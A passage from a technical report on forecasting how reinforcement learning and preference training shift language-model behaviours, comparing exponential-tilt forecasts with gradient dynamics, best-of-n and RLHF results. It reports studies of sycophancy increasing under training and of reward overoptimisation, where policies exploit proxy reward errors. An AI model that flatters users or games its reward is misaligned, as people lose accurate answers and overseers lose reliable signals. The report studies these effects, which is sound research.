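The first bracket is the error from treating training as a tilt. The second is sampling error, the only part that more responses can reduce. Best-of-n can help tell the two apart because it involves no training. If the samples predict best-of-n well but not the result of reinforcement learning, the error is probably in the first bracket. The test is weaker when training moves the model much further than best-of-n could at any practical n, because the samples may lack the high-reward responses that matter.

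### Gradient steps are not tilts

A policy gradient method changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. In a simple case, one prompt has two kinds of response, with and without a feature. Each kind has one adjustable score, or logit, θ₁ with the feature and θ₀ without it. A softmax exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the probability of each kind, so the log-odds of the feature are L = θ₁ − θ₀.

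GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Let s be the reward gap d divided by that standard deviation. The group's mean reward lies a fraction p of the way from the mean for responses without the feature to the mean for those with it, so responses with the feature have an average advantage of (1 − p)s and the others −ps.

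Each sampled response moves the logit of its own kind in proportion to its advantage. The total movement of a logit is therefore the share of responses of that kind times their average advantage:

change in θ₁ per step = κη · p · (1 − p)s

change in θ₀ per step = −κη · (1 − p) · ps.

Here κη is a constant of the training recipe, which includes the learning rate. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

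dL/dt = 2κη · s · p(1 − p).

The *Beam Model Technical Report* forecasts behaviours with this equation, fitting κη on one completed run and reusing it for others. The underlying gradient, probability times advantage, is a standard result, stated as a lemma in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a model that chooses among several fixed policies.

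In this two-kind model, the tilt raises a feature's log-odds by d for each unit of β, whatever the feature's prevalence p. The gradient raises them at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 when p is 1% and 0.09 when p is 10%. The log-odds of the rarer feature therefore start rising about nine times more slowly, even if the reward favours both features equally.

Integrating the equation gives (1/o − o − 2 log o)/(2κηs) as the number of steps needed to reach 50%, where o is the starting odds. The table's values are for a constant 2κηs of 0.1, which is a reasonable assumption if the reward's spread comes mostly from other differences between responses.

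| Starting prevalence | βd needed to reach 50% under the tilt | Gradient steps needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 36 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 133 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1,080 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 10,100 |

A tilt strong enough to raise one feature from 10% to 50% would raise another with the same reward gap from 1% to 8.3%. Gradient training takes 133 steps to bring the first feature to 50%, and by then the second has only reached 1.15%. The rare feature has not had time to spread, so a forecaster who looked at the run at that point might wrongly conclude that the reward did not depend on it.

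The extra factor appears when the size of a step is measured by the change in parameters. Natural policy gradient removes this factor by measuring the change in probabilities instead. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for a softmax policy, the natural policy gradient update multiplies each probability by an exponential of the advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes the same update as maximising reward minus the KL divergence from the current policy. If the reward is fixed, K of these steps of size 0.01 are exactly equivalent to a single tilt with β = 0.01K.

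In continuous time this gives the earlier equation for how tilted probabilities change with β, which evolutionary game theorists call the replicator equation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes the same comparison for GRPO. A small KL-regularised step follows the plain replicator equation, while GRPO's drift first multiplies the advantages by the derivatives of the softmax. According to *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), ordinary softmax gradients are slow to raise the probability of an unlikely action because of the additional factor of probability. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training with these gradients can take exponential time or worse in problems with many successive decisions.

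A KL penalty changes where the run stops, but it doesn't remove the delay. Without normalisation, and with L₀ for the starting log-odds, the speed becomes proportional to

p(1 − p) · [d − (L − L₀)/β].

This is zero at L = L₀ + βd, the value under the tilted distribution. Rare features therefore eventually reach their forecast values, but they are furthest from them if the developer stops early. A run with no KL penalty has no such equilibrium, so the forecaster has to predict how far training will move the model.

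The slowdown is milder when the feature alone decides a pass-or-fail reward. The standard deviation is then √(p(1 − p)), so s = 1/√(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the log-odds then move at a speed proportional to √(p(1 − p)). If groups are large, a feature at 1% should therefore start only three times more slowly than one at 10%. But with eight responses per group, most groups contain no response with the rare feature, and the paper's exact formula for finite groups gives a ratio of about eight.

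### Equally rewarded features can diverge

The tilt preserves the ratio between any two responses with the same reward, but ordinary gradient updates do not. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that among the highest-reward policies in their mixture, the one that starts out most common becomes increasingly common relative to the others.

Suppose 20% of responses use method A, 10% use method B and 70% use method C. A and B earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0. There is no KL penalty, and training continues until C falls to 1% of responses.

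| Method | Reward | Base model | Tilt | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | 66% | 92.5% |
| B | 1 | 10% | 33% | 6.5% |
| C | 0 | 70% | 1% | 1% |

Method B becomes more common at first, while there is still probability to take from C, but B ends up rarer than in the base model. A forecast from the tilt would get the direction of B's change wrong even with unlimited samples.

Training on a finite batch makes this worse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a correct solution that never appears in the batch receives no gradient of its own and loses probability as the sampled ones gain. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) finds that such solutions still get no direct reinforcement when the objective includes a KL penalty and clipping (a limit on how far one update can move the policy). If a feature has a prevalence of 0.1% and each batch has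 32 prompts with eight responses each, about 77% of batches will contain no response with the feature. Its early progress therefore depends heavily on chance.

### Group normalisation gives hard prompts more weight

Suppose a verifier accepts a share q of the responses to a prompt. The rewards have a mean of q and a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), so an accepted response has an advantage of

(1 − q)/√(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q),

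and a rejected one has −√(q/(1 − q)). *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works out the same values from the number of correct answers in a group. An accepted response has an advantage of 3 on a prompt with q = 10%, 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. A habit that accompanies rare successes on hard prompts therefore gets a strong push each time it appears.

These successes are also few, so the prompt as a whole does not get three times the weight. Bay and Yearick prove that, for a pass-or-fail reward, the update from one group equals

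σ · (average gradient of passing responses − average gradient of failing responses),

where σ is the group's standard deviation and each gradient is the one that would make that response more likely. The push is largest when half of the responses pass. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, has σ² in place of σ. Dividing by σ thus raises the weight of very hard and very easy prompts relative to the middling ones, compared with the raw reward.

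Bay and Yearick estimated how large the effect could be from the pass rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 maths problems. Problems with a pass rate below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total push without the division and 24.7% with it, assuming very large groups. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The difference is smaller because a group contributes nothing if its responses all pass or all fail, as 44% of groups of eight would at the starting pass rates.

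This can change the sign of a forecast. Suppose a model checks its working in 40% of responses to every prompt. On the hard half of the prompts, 5% of responses pass, and the covariance between checking and passing is +0.02. On the other half, 50% pass and the covariance is −0.03. The average covariance is −0.005, so with the raw reward and β = 1, the first-order forecast is that checking falls by 0.5 percentage points. Dividing each covariance by its prompt's standard deviation gives +0.092 and −0.060, so the forecast becomes a rise of 1.6 points. With groups of eight, however, Bay and Yearick's formula reduces the predicted change to 54% of its large-group value on the hard prompts and 93% on the others, which makes the forecast a fall of 0.3 points.

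The forecaster can avoid most of this error before training. To do so, the forecaster divides the base-model samples into groups of the size that training will use, calculates each response's advantage exactly as the training code will, and averages the product of feature and advantage. This average replaces the covariance in the first-order forecast.

The standard estimator also divides each response's loss by its length, so one token in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token response. It is unclear how much these divisions matter in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on school maths problems for 80 steps. Final accuracy was 52.6% with the standard estimator, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without either division. The standard run was about 1 point below the average of the other two,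 which themselves differed by 1.5 points. Runs with similar accuracy may still differ in how much features such as checking spread.

### A flat reward slows everything down

A reward can rank responses correctly and still be a poor guide to training if it gives nearly the same score to everything the model is likely to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the time policy gradient training needs to raise expected reward by a given amount. The limit grows in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to any reward function tracked during training, including the true quality that the reward model is supposed to measure.

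The tilt also predicts little change when rewards hardly vary, since the mean reward rises by about β · V, but the run may not even reach the planned β in the time available. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can give clearly different rewards to one base model's outputs and nearly equal rewards to another's. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new model will learn as fast as an earlier one did from the same reward.

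In principle, group normalisation should offset a small spread, because it rescales any differences. But Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory hold in experiments with GRPO and other methods, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

For group-normalised training, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the growth of the mean reward R as

dR/dt = κη · σ_R,

where σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. The reward rises quickly while responses differ in quality and levels off as they become alike. This formula follows if each response's log-probability changes in proportion to its advantage, as it would under a tilt. It does not follow from the two-logit model. If the feature alone decided a pass-or-fail reward, that model would give 2κησ_R³, which is about 50 times smaller at a pass rate of 1%. Reflection's two equations are therefore separate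 approximations, and a fit to the growth of the reward is not by itself evidence for the equation about rare behaviours.

### Prompts share parameters

The tilt treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Let F(x) be the mean of the feature on prompt x and J(x′) the expected reward on a training prompt x′. A gradient step of size α changes the parameters by α times the sum of the gradients ∇J(x′). To first order, the feature on x then changes by

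α · Σ ∇F(x) · ∇J(x′),

where the sum runs over the training prompts. Each term is an inner product, found by multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. It is positive if the parameter change that earns more reward on x′ also makes the feature more common on x.

Writing the gradients as averages over responses shows what the tilt leaves out. For independent responses y to x and y′ to x′,

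∇F(x) · ∇J(x′) = average of (f − mean f) · (r′ − mean r′) · K(y, y′),

where K(y, y′) is the inner product of ∇log π(y|x) and ∇log π(y′|x′). It measures how much making y′ more likely also makes y more likely. If K is 1/π(y|x) when y and y′ are the same response to the same prompt, and zero otherwise, the formula reduces to the covariance. In a real network, K can be large for any two responses that have something in common. Samples and rewards provide no information about K, which requires the model's weights.

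Suppose training on one prompt raises the model's rate of agreement with the user from 30% to 50% by changing a parameter that shifts the log-odds of agreement on a second prompt by the same amount. If the model agreed 10% of the time on the second prompt before training, it will agree 20.6% of the time afterwards, although the tilt predicts no change on that prompt.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a case in which nearly all of the effect is of this kind. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, on a mixture of two personas. Alice answers questions marked "Distribution: A" correctly and refuses those marked "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model adopted each persona about half the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. This made the model adopt Alice on both sets, so accuracy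 rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, even though both sets contained the same questions.

The result did not depend on the artificial labels. In another version, with Gemma 3 4B, one persona answered only school science questions and the other only reading comprehension questions. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on that task from 17% to 34%, while accuracy on science fell from 37% to zero. The researchers designed these models to fail and do not claim that natural failures look like this, so the experiments show only how large the spillover can be.

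### The covariance goes out of date

Reweighting accounts for the shift in covariance as good responses become more common, but not for changes in the reward a feature receives. If the model gets better at carrying out a method, the method's reward gap grows, and no weighting of the original samples will reflect the improvement.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, separate the two effects in a controlled setting. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar arithmetic by working either forward from the start or backward from the result. The goal in some puzzles is to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it is to find the unknown starting number. Working backward suits the second kind. A model taught both methods initially chose between them at random. During reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, it learned to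 match the method to the puzzle within about 40 steps, but its accuracy kept rising long after that.

Their results for models taught a single method indicate how much the reward gap changed during reinforcement learning. On the harder unknown-number puzzles, the backward-only model's solve rate rose from 38.9% to 96.0%, while the forward-only model's rose from 10.7% to 11.0%. The gap in favour of working backward therefore grew from about 28 points to 85.

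This affects the forecast of which method the model uses, as well as the forecast of its accuracy. If the mixed model began with the same success rates and used each method half the time, about 78% of its correct answers came from working backward. Assuming the puzzles are alike, a tilt towards correct answers could not raise the share of backward solutions much above that. But the mixed model solved 94.1% of these puzzles after training, so with success rates of 96% for working backward and 11% for the other method, it must have worked backward about 98% of the time.

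The weight of each prompt changes too. As the model learns to pass more prompts reliably, more groups contain only passing responses and contribute nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts for 150 steps and found that the share of such groups rose towards 100%, almost exactly as their formula predicts from the current pass rates. A forecast based on the starting mixture will give too much weight to prompts that the model soon learns to pass.

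### Responses that were not in the sample

Almost none of the long responses the model writes during training will appear word for word in the base-model sample. This does not make the forecast wrong if the sample contains responses with similar features and rewards. The forecast fails when training produces a way of responding that the sample did not represent at all.

The evidence on how often new methods emerge in training is mixed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw none. The forward-only and backward-only models levelled off at about 60% and 50% accuracy on the harder puzzles, because neither discovered the method it lacked. Models learned to chain several puzzles together only if the fine-tuning data included short chains. They note that this result is in tension with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they had learned separately. They also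 acknowledge that longer training on difficult data appears to produce new abilities.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the result of reinforcement learning depends on whether the base model ever produces a complete success. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits. All three performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but in 64 attempts at each of 150 held-out problems, none completed a sequence that used both. After identical reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved nothing, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, succeeded in 47.6% of attempts.

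The training logs contain the explanation for the exception: before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. If 0.3% of prompts are solvable, a set of 150 has a 64% chance of containing none, so finding none in the held-out set was unsurprising. The seemingly new ability was already present, but so rare that 9,600 samples had missed it. This is strictly a sampling error, and it is another reason to sample from the training prompts themselves. The experiments used small models and synthetic tasks, so they don't show how often larger models learn something truly beyond the base model's ability.

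### The reward on unfamiliar responses

A training run may depart from the forecast because the policy moves towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores can be erratic. The base-model samples contain few such responses, so the forecaster has seen few of those scores. The reward model's mistakes do not in themselves make the forecast wrong, because the forecast uses the same reward as training.

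A reward model's published accuracy may be misleading if the outputs it scores in training differ substantially from those in the benchmark. Razin and colleagues note that benchmarks use a fixed set of outputs, while in training the reward model scores whatever the current policy writes. Judges can also become less reliable as the material gets longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes this problem with long documents, and Reflection responded by generating some of its long-document tasks from databases, so that a rule could check the answers.

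These errors matter more when forecasting quality than when forecasting prevalence. A forecaster who expects answers to improve because the reward will rise is assuming that the reward will still track quality at the end of the run.

### Re-estimating from checkpoints

A developer can correct some of these errors by repeating the forecast during the run, each time from the latest checkpoint. This need not take much more sampling, because training already samples and scores responses from a recent version of the policy. For example, Reflection regraded a sample of Beam's training responses on a finer scale to track how often Beam answered, hedged or declined.

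Suppose a feature starts at 10% with s = 0.5, and its log-odds rise by 0.2 in the first 50 steps. Then κη is about 0.2/(50 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.044. The prevalence is now 12.0%, and if s has not changed, the equation predicts about 14.6% after another 50 steps. If new samples show that s has risen to 0.8, the prediction becomes 16.5%. Updating the forecast this way helps only if checkpoints are close together. In the arithmetic experiment, the model settled on a method within 40 steps, so a first update at step 50 would have come too late.

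| Source of error | How it shows in the run | Whether new estimates from checkpoints repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps instead of a tilt | Rare features lag behind common ones with the same reward gap | Only if the new forecast uses the gradient equation |
| Group normalisation | Errors differ between hard and easy prompts | Yes, though normalising the base-model samples removes most of it beforehand |
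| Low reward variance | Reward and KL divergence barely rise | Yes, by matching the forecast to the reward reached so far |
| Shared parameters | Features change on prompts outside the training set | No. Checkpoints measure the spillover so far, which one can only extrapolate |
| Outdated covariance | The reward gap differs from one checkpoint to the next | Yes, if the checkpoints are close together |
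| New kinds of response | A fresh search finds features that the first one did not | Only once the new responses have appeared |
| Reward errors on unfamiliar responses | Reward rises but human ratings do not | For prevalence, yes. For quality, only with new human ratings |

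## How forecasts compared with best-of-n selection and RLHF

Researchers have rarely made a forecast from base-model samples and then checked it against a trained model. Shapira and colleagues come closest. They tested whether reward gaps predict if best-of-n will raise or lower sycophancy. Most other evidence comes from studies that measured the effects of optimisation without forecasting them, or that compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning for another purpose.

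### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison measures the feature on the same prompts and with the same labeller before and after optimisation. Otherwise a change in the prompts or the labelling can look like a change in the model. Even then, the measured change is noisy. If about 30% of responses have the feature and the forecaster labels 1,000 independent responses from each model, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so an observed rise of 3 points would be weak evidence of any change.

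The forecaster must also set the amount of optimisation, β, without looking at how much the feature changed. If the reward gap is positive, some β will usually reproduce whatever rise occurred, so choosing β to fit that rise doesn't test the forecast. The forecaster should choose β from the run's KL divergence or mean reward and use the same value for every feature. Best-of-n avoids this problem because the developer chooses n.

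The forecast then has to beat simple alternatives, starting with a forecast of no change. Suppose four features change by +6, −2, +1 and 0 percentage points, and the forecasts are +4, −1, +2 and +1. The absolute errors add up to 5 points for these forecasts and 9 for a forecast of no change, so forecasting from the samples and rewards reduces the total error by 44%.

A stricter baseline uses each feature's prevalence p but ignores the reward by giving every feature the same gap d. Because the first-order effect is proportional to p(1 − p), almost any method would forecast the largest change for the feature with prevalence closest to 50%. Forecasts can therefore correlate well with the sizes of the observed changes even if the measured gaps contributed nothing.

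Best-of-n forecasts should be tested on newly drawn responses, because reusing the samples behind the forecast would check only the arithmetic. An accurate forecast confirms that the samples, scores and labels are sound, but testing the assumption that RLHF ends near the tilted distribution requires a model trained with RLHF.

### Reward gaps and sycophancy under best-of-n

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added a hint about what the user believed. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user doubted the model's previous answer and asked whether it was sure. Each combination of benchmark and wording had between 254 and 1,000 prompts.

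Each prompt had 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, elicited with a different system prompt for each kind. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

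Sampling noise alone could produce a share of this size. If the true gap were −0.1 standard deviations of the reward on every prompt, the standard error of 0.18 calculated earlier would still make the estimate positive on 29% of them. The important question is whether the prompts with positive estimates behave differently when someone optimises against the reward.

Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n with a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fine-tuned on demonstrations. They did not instruct this model to agree with the user or to correct them. As forecast, when n increased, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on the prompts with a positive gap and less often on the others.

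Some of this success was guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the winning responses. The informative result is that the gaps carried over from one model's instructed responses to another model's ordinary ones. Instructed responses can receive quite different rewards from ordinary ones, but here the difference was too small to make the predicted direction wrong on average.

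The test checks only the direction of the change, so it cannot show whether the formulas give the right size. It also compares averages over two large groups of prompts, which can hide many individual errors. If the forecast direction were right on 70% of prompts and every prompt moved by 10 points, the group average would still move 4 points in the forecast direction. A prompt-by-prompt score would need its own baseline, since always forecasting a fall would be right on 60–70% of prompts if the measured signs were all correct.

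The two system prompts may also have produced responses in different styles. Shapira and colleagues note that a reward model might give higher scores to the agreeing responses for their encouraging tone rather than for the agreement itself, and they did not control for length or sentiment. This matters for a forecast only if ordinary agreeing responses lack that tone, because otherwise the tone is part of why optimisation favours them.

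### The PPO checkpoint

The same study includes an RLHF model, trained from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. On the full set of prompts, the PPO model was more sycophantic than its starting model.

The measured gaps do not clearly predict this rise in sycophancy, so it is not clearly a second success for the forecast. If 35% of prompts have a positive gap, the rest have a negative gap of the same size, and the starting prevalence is the same on all of them, then the average covariance is proportional to 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. The first-order forecast is then that sycophancy falls. It would forecast a rise only if the positive gaps were at least 1.9 times as large as the negative ones, or if the model's agreement rate were closer to 50% on the positive-gap prompts.

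The proper test would have been to compare the two checkpoints separately on positive-gap and negative-gap prompts. The appendix describes this comparison, but the main text gives the PPO result only for all prompts together. Shapira and colleagues also don't state that PPO used any of the three reward models they scored with. If it used another, the gaps describe a different optimisation. The test questions were not chosen to match the PPO training prompts either, so the rise in sycophancy could be spillover from training on other prompts, which the tilt does not cover. The result fits the general claim that RLHF can amplify sycophancy, but it is weak evidence about whether a forecast from samples would have worked.

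### When best-of-n and training disagree

An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), applied both methods to sycophancy, with a less clear-cut result. It optimised against the preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. The study distinguished three habits: changing an answer to fit the user's belief (answer sycophancy), praising a text more because the user likes it (feedback sycophancy), and repeating a user's mistake (mimicry).

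Best-of-n selection against this preference model reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry, but feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased during the reinforcement learning phase of Claude 2's training. A forecast based on best-of-n would therefore have been wrong about the direction of the change in mimicry.

Best-of-n and training could have given different results for several reasons. The best-of-n result applies to the base model that Sharma and colleagues sampled from, while training used its own mix of prompts. Mimicry could have spread from those prompts to the test questions through shared parameters. Training may also have moved the model further than best-of-n did, and a change can reverse as optimisation gets stronger. To separate these explanations, researchers could run best-of-n on the training prompts from the checkpoint where training began, then compare the best-of-n and trained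 policies at the same mean reward.

### How much preference training changes sycophancy

Work by Sharma and colleagues helped establish the view that learning from human preferences makes models sycophantic. Later work suggests that its effect on sycophancy is mixed, so "sycophancy will rise" is a poor default forecast.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open model families at each stage of training. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a variant called APO, both of which train the policy directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The table gives the change in each sycophancy score over that stage, in percentage points.

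| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer after a rebuttal | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Validating the user in social and personal advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine cases. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by 3.5 points on average, so a forecast from samples would need a smaller error to improve on it. It would also need separate estimates for two kinds of sycophancy, because Tülu 3 became more likely to agree with a user's opinion but less likely to abandon a correct answer.

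Most of the behaviour was present before preference training. In every case, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. This is consistent with the covariance theory, which allows a feature to move in either direction. But a developer who finds that a model is sycophantic after preference training cannot infer that the reward caused it.

The comparison is not perfectly fair by the standard above. The rebuttal score covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, which may differ between checkpoints, and the opinion score leaves out responses without a clear stance. Some of the smaller changes could therefore arise because different responses were counted.

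Yang, Zehr and colleagues made no forecast, but someone still could, because the checkpoints and preference data are public. This would mean training a reward model on the comparisons, scoring samples from the fine-tuned checkpoint, and comparing the forecasts with the nine outcomes. The reward could not come from the finished DPO model, because its implied reward is computed from the log-ratio of the trained policy to the starting one, and tilting the starting model by that reward returns the trained policy by construction.

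A developer might try to predict the direction of change from the preference data instead of from samples. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much each response in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed less than the other response from the share in which it agreed more. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (judged by crowdworkers), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (judged by annotators in five countries).

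These averages hide differences that could reverse a forecast. For moral or interpersonal claims that the grader marked invalid, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Many positive margins came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as valid factual claims, so a forecast of agreement with false beliefs needs to be based on cases where the belief is false.

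Even a modest preference for agreement can imply a large change under the tilt. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 35.5% of the time and lost 24.9%. Ignoring ties and other differences between pairs, a reward model fitted to these rates would score the more agreeable response log(35.5/24.9) = 0.35 higher. At β = 1, this gap raises a feature's frequency from 30% to about 38%. At β = 10, which corresponds to DPO's default KL coefficient, the frequency rises to 94%.

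No preference stage that Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured produced a change anywhere near that size. Their models learned from different data, so this isn't a direct test, but it is a good reason to match β to the KL divergence or reward a run reaches rather than take it from the training configuration. In a related experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on judge rubrics selected for favouring agreement. Inappropriate agreement ended only 2.95 points higher than with paired rubrics that suppressed the same values.

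### Equal KL or equal reward

Whether a best-of-n result predicts a training run can depend on whether the two are matched on KL or on reward. The classic evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimised policies against weaker proxy reward models trained on the gold model's labels. In this report's terms, the proxy score is the reward and the gold score is the feature.

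With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d).

With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in the proxy. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had usually gained less than best-of-n, and its score began to fall at a higher divergence. But the relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods.

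This favours matching best-of-n to an RLHF run by reward rather than by KL divergence. The best-of-n gold score at the run's KL divergence would usually overestimate improvement early in training, whereas the score at the run's mean proxy reward would be closer. Runs with a KL penalty are an exception. The penalty raised the proxy score that a run could reach at a given KL without measurably improving the gold score, so matching by proxy reward would overstate the gold score while it is still rising.

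Base-model samples can forecast the start of the curve without any fitting. The first-order effect, given earlier, is √(2 · KL) · Cov(f, r)/(standard deviation of r). If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy, the forecast gain under a tilt of 0.5 nats is 0.6. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold this close to the base model, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, while the first-order effect has a finite slope. The later decline is harder to forecast because it depends on high-scoring responses that an ordinary sample may lack.

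In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a proxy of only 70 million. The gold score began to fall at large n under best-of-n, and collapsed after a few thousand steps under RLHF. One answer from the overoptimised model kept using phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy gave that answer a score of 7.1, while the gold model gave it −0.9.

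The best-of-n samples, 12,500 per prompt, correspond to a KL divergence of at most 8.4 nats. They were enough to show that the gold score would eventually fall. They are much less likely to have contained the repetitive text that training finally produced, because the starting model would hardly ever write it.

More recent work adds the amount of preference data to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model optimisation as choosing among responses whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed. If developers have M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in gold reward is at most

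σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards and q is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the limit is σ√(2K), which equals the first-order KL formula for a proxy that correlates perfectly with the gold reward. When the data term is smaller, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.69 nats to it, so the benefit of more data grows very slowly.

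Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of this relationship using 1,000 prompts with 600 responses each, a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variance for both best-of-n and the exponential tilt, which is evidence that the two behave alike on realistic rewards. However, both procedures reuse responses from the starting model, and with 600 per prompt, best-of-n reaches at most 5.4 nats. The results therefore do not show that a trained policy would follow the same curve.

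*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies policies trained with methods such as DPO. These methods have no proxy reward model, so the paper uses GPT-4's preferences between responses in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Finding a similar curve for different algorithms makes it more plausible that measurements of one can inform estimates for another. But the paper fitted the constants to finished runs, so it did not test whether the formula could forecast the results.

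### Length

Length is the easiest feature to forecast because it is exactly measurable in the stored samples. It also accounted for much of what early RLHF achieved. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found on three datasets that RLHF relied on longer responses "to a surprising extent", and questioned whether some of its reported improvements were real.

They were studying how RLHF works and did not test a forecast from samples. If the reward also favours longer answers among the starting model's responses to the same prompt, the covariance between length and reward would give the right direction for the change in length, but not necessarily its size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that small models, and models trained with a small KL budget, extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length. Two models could therefore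 start with the same covariance and end up writing answers of different lengths.

Nor is a rise in length inevitable, as the shorter answers after training on maths prompts in *Where and What to Reward?* showed.

### Choosing a reward model in advance

Developers often make a cruder forecast when they choose a reward model by its benchmark score. They assume that a reward model that picks the better of several stored responses will also train a better policy. This forecast concerns overall quality rather than a particular feature, but researchers have checked it against trained models.

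Accuracy on stored responses alone appears to be a poor predictor of RLHF results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared reward models' benchmark scores with the results of RLHF. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, tended to produce worse policies. This may be partly because the top models' scores had become so close that their ranking no longer reflected the differences that mattered in training.

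In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, mostly from new human prompts, in which the reward model usually has to find the one correct response among four. They then used reward models for both best-of-n and PPO. Scores on the test correlated strongly with best-of-n results. For PPO, the scores were helpful but not enough to choose a reward model.

The main reason was a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. PPO could do much worse when the two came from different model families, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. Best-of-n needs only a good ranking of existing responses, whereas PPO needs rewards that give a useful direction at every step and stay reliable as the responses change. One possible cause of PPO's worse results is low reward variance, which Razin and colleagues studied. This variance depends on the policy as well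 as the reward model.

Malik and colleagues' finding implies that if the reward model has a different lineage from the policy, a successful forecast of best-of-n is weaker evidence than usual of how the policy will behave after PPO.

### Shifts that nobody predicted in Tülu 3

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray and colleagues looked for a way to predict how training would change habits a model had picked up by accident. They followed Tülu 3 from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The habits included giving very short answers in Malay or Indonesian, and leaving out any introduction when a prompt contained the phrase "Write a Python function".

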